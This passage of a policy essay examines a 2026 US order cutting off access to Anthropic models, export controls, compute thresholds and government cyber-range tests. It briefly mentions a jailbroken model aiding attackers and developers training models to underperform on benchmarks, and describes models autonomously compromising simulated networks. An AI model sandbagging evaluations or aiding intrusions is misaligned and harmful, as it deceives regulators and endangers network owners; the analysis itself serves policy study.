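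Europe was trying to reduce its dependence on American technology before the order. The European Commission had published its technological sovereignty package nine days earlier, on June 3. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, though the financing is unsettled, and notes that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft. The June order gave supporters of such policies a vivid example, which politicians cited. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a wake-up call. Governments paying extra for weaker European models would be better evidence of a shift away from American ones than speeches like his.

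European researchers disagree about whether that would be money well spent. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build anything to compete with Fable 5 and would rather it secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centers and backed by trade threats.

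The costs support Röttger's position. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They think most countries can instead afford their own data centers running open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would keep a ministry's systems running through another loss of access like the one in June, though with a weaker model than the one it had lost.

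Critics also predict that frustrated allies will turn to China. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* considers Chinese offerings the most likely alternative for a country that fears being cut off. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) cites experts who think erratic access decisions undercut Washington's campaign to export American AI. The subtitle of the Peterson Institute for International Economics' *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, published in July, likewise warns that ad hoc controls on models could help China. But Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Peterson analysis, say Beijing could also restrict future models, for instance if somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A country that had already downloaded the weights would keep them but might not get the next version.

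Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the volatility of US policy itself undercuts international work on AI safety and governance. This seems right, at least for business decisions. A company can plan around a strict rule that stays the same for five years more easily than around an order issued on a Friday evening and lifted eighteen days later.

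### Defenders without their tools

One objection is that an order meant to stop attackers also takes tools away from the people protecting hospitals, banks and power grids. Before June 12, according to Clubic, Anthropic had given about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Japan, India and Australia, access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. These organizations worked in energy, water, health and telecommunications, and all of them lost access at once. More than 120 specialists signed an open letter to the Commerce Department contesting the order, and Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, argued for lifting it in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

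The number of organizations cut off is the strongest evidence here. The harm is harder to measure, because nobody can easily count the flaws that defenders would have found in those eighteen days, or the attacks that would have failed as a result. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that frontier systems may already be finding vulnerabilities faster than organizations can fix them. A water company with a backlog of two hundred known flaws would lose little by going eighteen days without a tool for finding more. They also note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without Mythos.

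A longer suspension would be worse, because attackers might not face the same restriction. A foreign intelligence service can run an open-weight model on its own machines or open accounts under false names, while a regulated hospital in Lyon has to obey the terms of service. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country could then lack the best models for defense while its attackers used models nearly as good. How close open models come to the frontier is disputed, but even if they are weaker, the argument holds as long as the order restricts defenders more than attackers.

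Critics sometimes argue both that the order hurt cyber defenders and that officials overstated how much Mythos increased the risk of attacks. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, has published separate commentaries making these claims. The claims are in tension because a model that finds flaws unusually well for a defender will usually find them for an attacker too, so the more a hospital loses when Commerce shuts off the model, the more an attacker could gain from it. Both claims can be true if safeguards and customer screening keep most attackers out, but Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards did so. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* is therefore too confident in stating that the shutdown certainly did not improve safety.

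### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Critics of model licensing often point out that the United States has tried to license software before. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporters of mass-market software generally had to limit their products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying keys on idle computers. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, and gave foreigners a 40-bit version.

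Foreigners obtained strong encryption despite US export controls. The regulations treated printed books more leniently than electronic files, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, carried the books to Europe and scanned them. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the controls' failure to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

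The controls also faced a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had neither a firm deadline for a final answer nor adequate access to a court. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it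 sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the regulations.

These cases would help a developer less than critics might hope. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and it declined to hold that all software is expressive. People don't read model weights that way. A developer would have a better speech claim for the model's answers, which are ordinary text, or for a paper explaining how it trained the model. But the panel's objections to official discretion and the lack of deadlines fit the June 2026 order very well.

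The practical comparison with encryption is weaker still for closed models. An encryption program is short, rests on published mathematics and works on any computer, and every customer receives a copy. Fable's subscribers have no copy to carry to Europe, so access ended everywhere when Anthropic switched the model off. The history of PGP is a good reason to doubt controls on open weights and published training methods, and perhaps on researchers' knowledge. It doesn't show that people will inevitably get around a control on a closed service, although customers can still turn to a competitor.

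The two-version browser may be the more useful precedent. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a system in which different countries receive weaker or stronger versions of the same American model. Export-grade encryption caused unexpected harm long after the law changed. Web servers, including some in the United States, still supported the weak keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. AI would probably not repeat this exact problem, because an American's chatbot does not have to switch to a weaker mode to communicate with a foreigner's. Weaker models abroad can still harm Americans, though, because American companies depend on foreign suppliers. If those suppliers check their code with a weaker model, the flaws they miss can end up in American products.

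### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the closer parallel for the diplomatic objection. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS signals until May 2000, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Other governments together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives: Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that promises of continued access are never fully credible, even between allies, and that the possibility of losing access was enough to make others build their own systems.

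Foreigners use both GPS and closed models without possessing the machinery, and one government can cut off their access. If anything, the AI case is stronger, because Washington used its power over Fable. But the risk of being cut off was only one reason other governments built rivals to GPS. Russia and China wanted navigation for their own armed forces, and European governments wanted work for their space industries.

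The GPS analogy is also weaker evidence of lost sales than critics suggest. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and European phones now use it alongside GPS, so the United States lost its monopoly but kept its users. Competing with American frontier models would also require Europe to keep spending on new ones, because a model may be outdated within a year, while a navigation satellite remains useful for a decade or more. However, a company that distrusts American models can already download the weights of a fairly good Chinese one for free, whereas GPS had no such readily available substitute in 2000. The likely response to licensing is therefore a quick but partial shift to open models rather than a European equivalent of Fable.

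### Controlling chips instead

Many opponents of model licensing would rather control chips. A country that replaces Fable with Mistral or Qwen will probably still run it on American-designed chips, so Washington keeps considerable leverage even when it loses the model customer. Officials can count chips, and nobody can copy one over the internet. Very few companies make chipmaking equipment. By American Action Forum's figures, the United States accounts for 41 percent of the value added in that equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each. Because Europe and Japan have such large shares, Washington also has a reason to avoid quarreling with allies over models. Euronews (2026) notes that the June order came just as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and critical minerals.

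The Hudson Institute argues that computing power will probably decide the competition with China and that Chinese chips are falling further behind, partly because of export controls. In a September 2025 analysis, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, answered the complaint that such controls ruin American suppliers by pointing to Nvidia's market value of about $4 trillion (FDD (2025)). Nvidia can therefore prosper under the controls, though it might have been worth more without them.

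The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips follows this approach. A data center needs licensed chips if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Even at full theoretical speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. Training the trillion-parameter model described earlier, which uses only 50 billion parameters per token, would take about two and a half months at full speed and perhaps six in practice. A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore train a respectable model, but not one of the largest. It could also run about thirty copies of a two-terabyte model it already had.

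In the same document, BIS extended its control over remote computing and removed its control over model weights. A Chinese company's rental of 1,000 H100s in Malaysia can now trigger a license requirement, while an American developer might be free to send the same company a closed model trained on 100,000 H100s, unless another rule about the customer or its purpose applied. This gap matters less in practice because developers keep such weights to themselves. The choice also makes legal sense, because BIS attached the license to the shipment of physical chips and so avoided the unsettled question of whether using a computer from abroad is itself an export.

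However, chip controls can't entirely replace model controls. They make it harder for a rival state to train and run its own large models, but they don't stop a criminal from misusing an American model through an ordinary subscription. Opponents of licensing who worry about such misuse have to rely on the developer's screening or on safety rules that apply to everyone.

Other critics reject both kinds of control. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force. They think scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories toward cheaper methods and open releases. The narrowing doesn't prove that the controls backfired, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also expects chip controls alone to largely fail,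 and not only because of smuggling. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed some sales. They take this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race, but it also suggests that China would pursue its own chips even if the United States sold it better ones.

### Carve-outs and the cost of an attack

Defenders of licensing reply that most of the harm to allies was avoidable. Commerce could have exempted hospitals, banks and security teams in friendly countries from the start, as it exempted some trusted partners two weeks later. This would have let most of the 150 Mythos partners keep working while shutting out anonymous subscribers. It would have helped less with Fable, because Anthropic had no quick way to vet Fable's ordinary foreign customers.

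Exemptions also create new grievances, as the January 2025 rule's list of favored places did. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that selective access can be used to extract concessions, such as limits on cooperation with China, and cite the conditions the United Arab Emirates accepted in its partnership with Washington. Macron objected to the switch itself, and an exemption that the commerce secretary can cancel by letter leaves the switch in place. A treaty or contract with a minimum notice period would do more to address his objection, though a government that believes it faces an emergency may ignore it.

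The other reply is that critics count the cost of the order but ignore the damage from an attack it might prevent. Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry about allied dependence, cite an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme losses from cyber incidents had quadrupled since 2017. NotPetya, the malicious software that spread from Ukraine that year, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide by the White House's estimate. Suppose the June suspension did a total of $1 billion of harm to Anthropic, its customers and America's reputation. (At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion every eighteen days, presumably mostly from models that stayed available.) The order would then have been worth its cost if it lowered the chance of another NotPetya by 10 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion attack by one point.

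Critics can accept this arithmetic and still oppose the order. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do everything the jailbroken Fable did, attackers used those models instead, and the chance of an attack hardly fell. It may have risen slightly while defenders were without Mythos. If Sacks was right about a working cyber weapon, a reduction of one percentage point in that chance is believable, and a $1 billion interruption looks cheap. Such an attack would also harm the French hospitals and Brazilian banks on whose behalf critics object to the order.

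## Does training compute identify dangerous models?

A license requirement can prevent an attack only if it applies to the models that make attacks easier. A threshold of 10^26 training operations can exempt a dangerous model trained with less compute or burden a harmless one trained with more. The second error matters more as the legal requirements get stricter.

### The case for a first filter

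Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defense of using training compute as the measure. They start from scaling laws, which describe the regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a version in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 29 percent. Models with lower loss usually do better at practical tasks, and a model that is better at programming is probably also better at writing malicious programs.

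That argument relies on three imperfect correlations, between compute and loss, loss and ability, and ability and risk. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well their targets can defend themselves, neither of which depends on how a company trained its model. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

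Supporters of a training compute threshold defend it mainly on practical grounds. A developer can calculate the figure from its plans before training starts. A cloud provider can check roughly how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could make a model do badly on a benchmark without making it less useful, but cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also cites the small number of chip suppliers as a reason compute suits regulators.

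The measure also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in computing time, excluding staff and experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations that had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of that amount, by the end of 2024.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should only be a first filter. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and the results should determine what the developer has to do. Their general rule is that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties.

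Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, was much more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In passages quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that lawmakers were using thresholds mostly to obtain reports and tests. That was a fair answer in 2024, but BIS then used the same number to require export licenses, and Hooker's criticism applies much more strongly to that use.

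### Big models that are not the most capable

The public record gives Hooker some support. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 scores 147.4 on Epoch's index of general capability, with a range of 144.63 to 149.95. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scores 150.0, just above the top of that range. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training compute, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the model as a break with the company's habit of making each generation about a hundred times larger. Another increase of that size would have required 10^27 operations.

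Coding, the skill most relevant to cyberattacks, is another example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4.5, and that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or at least than an updated version of it.

A compute threshold also covers models that have little to do with weapons. Epoch's list of models that probably used more than 10^25 operations in training includes the video generators Sora and Veo. These may raise concerns about faked footage, but export controls on them are not needed to prevent cyberattacks.

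### How dangerous models can stay below the line

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in December 2026, and the newer model's developer could export its weights without a license if the threshold stayed fixed.

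Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but the rule would then cover more developers, many of them small. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, which would reduce the cost of Heim and Koessler's $70 million training run to less than $30 million. Pistillo and Villalobos note that an early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 took another approach. It would have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This tracks ability better, but developers would have to predict a model's benchmark scores to know whether the law applied. Legislators dropped the wording before they passed the bill.

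A developer or user can also use more compute after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can have any model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Training compute totals exclude this additional compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. Beyond that, the gains level off for most tasks but continue further in mathematics and coding.

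An intelligence service looking for one flaw in a bank's software might pay a thousand times as much for an answer, though few ordinary customers would. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

Pistillo and Villalobos would add the excess run-time compute to the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the threshold would then depend on how somebody uses the model as well as on the model itself. That is awkward for any regulator and close to unworkable for exports of weights, because the recipient decides how much compute to spend on each answer after the copy has left the country. The same paper suggests a second, lower training threshold as a possible remedy, which would be simpler to apply but would presumably cover many models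 that nobody intends to run with so much compute.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the problem to grow as companies rely less on pretraining, the long initial run on general data. Data from Epoch's dashboard support this. The best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of the difference comes from extra training, which a training-compute total can include, but part comes from the time the models spend on each question.

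Distillation lets a developer reuse the compute that went into an earlier model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the new model needs up to about ten times less compute to reach similar ability. The export rule's note on teacher models addressed this, but it required a calculation that only the teacher's owner could complete. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler threshold of 10^25 for any distilled model. Regulators could apply it without knowing the teacher's size, but it would also cover models distilled from small teachers. They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a developer uses only to produce smaller ones and never releases. An inspector who looks only at products on the market would miss it.

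The drafters have to decide how much fine-tuning to count. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Counting every adjustment would take a lot of work, since the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama at the end of 2024.

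Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They base this figure on the scaling law, under which reducing loss by 2 percent, about the smallest change researchers can reliably tell from noise, takes 14.4 percent more compute. The rule would catch a developer who retrains a model under another name, but it would miss fine-tuning that uses little compute to remove safeguards. Removing safeguards matters more to an attacker than a slightly lower loss.

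Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because in nearly every case they knew of, the later stages used no more than about 14 percent as much. That advice is less sound now, because developers of reasoning models put much more compute into later training.

Specialized biological models usually fall far below the general threshold, whatever the drafters decide about fine-tuning. According to Heim and Koessler, a model that predicts protein structures needs roughly a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose one. The October 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which one model had probably reached by mid-2024. On Heim and Koessler's figures, that much compute costs only about $70,000, so such a threshold would cover many university laboratories. They are also unsure that it would capture the right models, because data quality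 matters more in biology and there is little research on how ability grows with compute. And because the lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a developer could add enough ordinary text to the training data to be subject to the higher general threshold instead.

Developers can also split a training run or relabel part of it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later spends another 6 × 10^25 on what it calls fine-tuning. The total of 1.5 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but each stage is below it. Pistillo and Villalobos found the October 2023 order unclear on whether to add the stages together. Counting cumulative compute, as the January 2025 rule did, fixes this and requires little of developers beyond careful records.

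A cumulative count leaves some room for evasion. One technique, model expansion, copies a small model's trained weights into a larger model and continues training from there, which reduces the compute needed by 20 to 76 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25, for models built this way. A developer can also stop just under the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and Brookings reports that some observers of California's law worry about this. By the scaling law above, stopping there instead of at 1.01 × 10^26 raises the loss by only about 0.3 percent.

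Drafters can therefore narrow most of these gaps. But training compute was attractive mainly because a developer could calculate it easily in advance, and every fix complicates that calculation by adding an exception, an estimate or a fact about another developer's model.

### How many models are above 10^26?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast 7 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 (range 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

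The publicly known total is far lower. Epoch AI's model-by-model list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations but gives only two estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch's likely range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below 10^26. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the third known model above 10^26, and in September 2026 Epoch still described it as the largest known training run.

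Only three models are known, against a forecast of 24, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because others may have gone uncounted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, which outsiders need to calculate training compute. Epoch can sometimes estimate compute from benchmark scores instead, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which now include most of the leading models.

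The available hardware suggests that the true count is well above three. BIS chose its threshold of 10^26 operations to be just beyond the models that existed at the time. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, by Epoch's estimate. It could carry out 10^26 operations in about 19 hours at full theoretical speed, and perhaps in two days in practice.

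On the other hand, GPT-5 shows that a leading company can make progress without a much larger training run, so the forecasts may also have assumed too much growth. Outsiders can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from secrecy and how much from smaller runs. The reporting duty in the October 2023 order would have given the government this information, which is a good argument for such a duty.

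### A line that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds defined relative to the largest training run so far, such as one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They expect this threshold to catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. With a fixed compute threshold, the number of new models caught rises each year.

On the known figures, a relative threshold would currently be stricter than the fixed one. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations, the relative threshold would be 5 × 10^25. It would cover about seven of the models with published estimates, including GPT-4.5 and possibly Google's Gemini Ultra, while the fixed threshold covers three.

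The comparison reverses once somebody trains a much larger model. If a company announced a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 would fall below it while remaining just as capable. This is reasonable for a testing agency with limited staff, which should spend its time on the newest systems. It makes much less sense for an export license, because a model that can help an attacker today can still help one after a competitor trains something bigger, at least until defenders catch up.

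A relative threshold is also harder to apply. A developer can check its own compute against 10^26 operations, but for a relative one it also has to know how much compute its largest competitor's run used. Regulators would have to collect that figure and publish either it or the resulting threshold. One very large video model could also raise the threshold for every chatbot. The floating floor in the January 2025 export rule depended on the best open-weight model, so it at least took some account of what foreigners could already obtain.

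### Where compute thresholds are still law

Federal law no longer uses the 10^26 threshold to restrict exports, and Third Way notes that the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models. State law still uses that threshold, and the European Union uses 10^25.

| | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26, including fine-tuning | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow safety protocols, report serious incidents |
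| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26, plus some distilled models | $100 million spent on compute, in the 2025 bill before signing | Disclose safety practices, report incidents within 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25, cumulative | Developer can rebut the presumption of risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes both as disclosure-based frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the two bills address different ways to evade the compute threshold. California counts fine-tuning and other modifications toward the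 total, while New York adds a clause on distillation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is the source for the 72-hour deadline.

California's history shows how much the duties attached to a compute threshold matter. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. In his veto message, he asked whether lawmakers should regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but imposes lighter duties. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, according to KPMG (2026).

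The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then evaluate the model, but exceeding the threshold does not by itself keep the model off the market. The developer can also argue that the model poses no such risk despite its training compute. Heim and Koessler approve of this because it allows regulators to use better evidence than a crude compute measure. The lower threshold creates more work, as Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed it by the end of 2028, though the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

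### Testing for dangerous abilities instead

A capability test measures what a model can do, so it doesn't rely on the loose link between training compute and risk. Testers can give a model a set of real software flaws and count how many it can exploit, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The same standard would then apply to small specialized models, heavily distilled models and very large ones. The Trump administration's voluntary reviews rely on tests of this kind.

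However, a developer can't test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so it can't use the results to decide how well to guard the weights during training. It may also have spent $100 million before learning that it needs a license for its main product. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter for these reasons, although they prefer them for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

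Tests can also miss abilities. Testers see only what they manage to get out of the model, and an attacker with better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning may get more. If later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, a quick test of an unimproved model is a poor guide to what somebody could do with its weights in a year. A developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law could also train its model to do badly on a known benchmark. Classified benchmarks, like those the June 2 order calls for, make this harder, but they also make it hard for honest developers to know whether their models are covered.

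Good testing requires close access to a model, preferably to a version without safeguards. Most regulators can't demand that from every developer in the world, so someone has to choose which models to test. Caputo raises this problem about the EU's law, which lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities as well as its compute. Because the Commission's AI Office can't examine every model, Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than its status as a mere presumption suggests. Capability tests are therefore a poor replacement for compute in choosing which models to examine, but they provide much better evidence about the models chosen.

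### From reporting to licensing

A reporting duty can be worthwhile even if it covers many harmless models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 24 models will be above the threshold at the end of 2026. Suppose only four of them would help an attacker. If reports and tests cost $2 million per model, the developers of the 20 harmless models would pay $40 million in total, which is a reasonable price for finding the other four. If a license requirement instead cost developers $200 million in foreign sales per model, the same 20 mistakes would cost them $4 billion, before counting what foreign customers lose.

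The harm from each kind of error depends on what the license covers. A false positive under the January 2025 rule would have done little harm, because developers rarely sold copies of weights, but it would do far more if the same threshold applied to subscriptions. A false negative is also worse under a licensing rule for weights than under a reporting rule. Officials can later ask about a model that a reporting threshold missed, but a developer whose model falls below a licensing threshold can lawfully send a copy abroad, and nobody can recall it.

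The best defense of BIS's choice is that it set the threshold above nearly every model then in existence. Heim and Koessler accept that a stricter duty can rest on compute if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few wealthy companies. BIS's threshold met that condition in January 2025, but it will affect more companies each year that it stays fixed.

A threshold of 10^26 operations is a defensible trigger for telling the government about a model, testing it and guarding its weights during testing, but it is a poor basis for deciding which foreigners may have the model afterward. Officials need the test results to make that decision, and the developer needs a way to challenge them. The January 2025 rule provided for neither. The developer of a harmless video model above the threshold could have applied for a license to send the weights to Brazil, but the application would have faced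 a presumption of denial, and evidence that the model was harmless would not have taken it off the control list.

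## Do frontier models help cyberattackers?

The cyber argument for restricting access depends on four claims: frontier models can do the work of an attack; attackers can get them to do it despite the developers' safeguards; attackers achieve more with these models than with the tools they already have; and defenders gain less from the models than attackers do. If any of these claims is false, cutting off access prevents little harm, or does more harm than it prevents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, accepts enough of these claims to call Mythos a national security risk that requires urgent action.

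### Simulated attacks on company networks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), both British government bodies, have published some of the most detailed tests. The NCSC advises British organizations on defending their systems, and AISI tests advanced models, often before release. Both have used simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model gets a goal and has to work through a long series of steps without human help.

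In March 2026 the NCSC reported how the best public models had done on a simulated attack of this kind over the previous eighteen months. Woodward and Rogoyski say the models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack. The models did much worse at tasks for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works from its compiled form), and whenever they had to manage several processes at once.

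Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack soon afterward. The attack, AISI's "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's separate expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

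With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a high rate. The more serious limitation is that the network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

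AISI's latest test, published on December 1, partly answers that. The range, called Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and gave it separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, unlike in The Last Ones, it did not plant a route in. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

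Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 74 percent unlikely under the same conditions.

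Those conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network. A standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The network had no cloud services, which is unusual today, and no real users.

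However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and a bigger budget or human help might have improved the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The assessment by Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, seems about right. Haigh said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

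OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk partly by whether a model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The Astra models came close to that description in Zero Energy. AISI gave them only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools.

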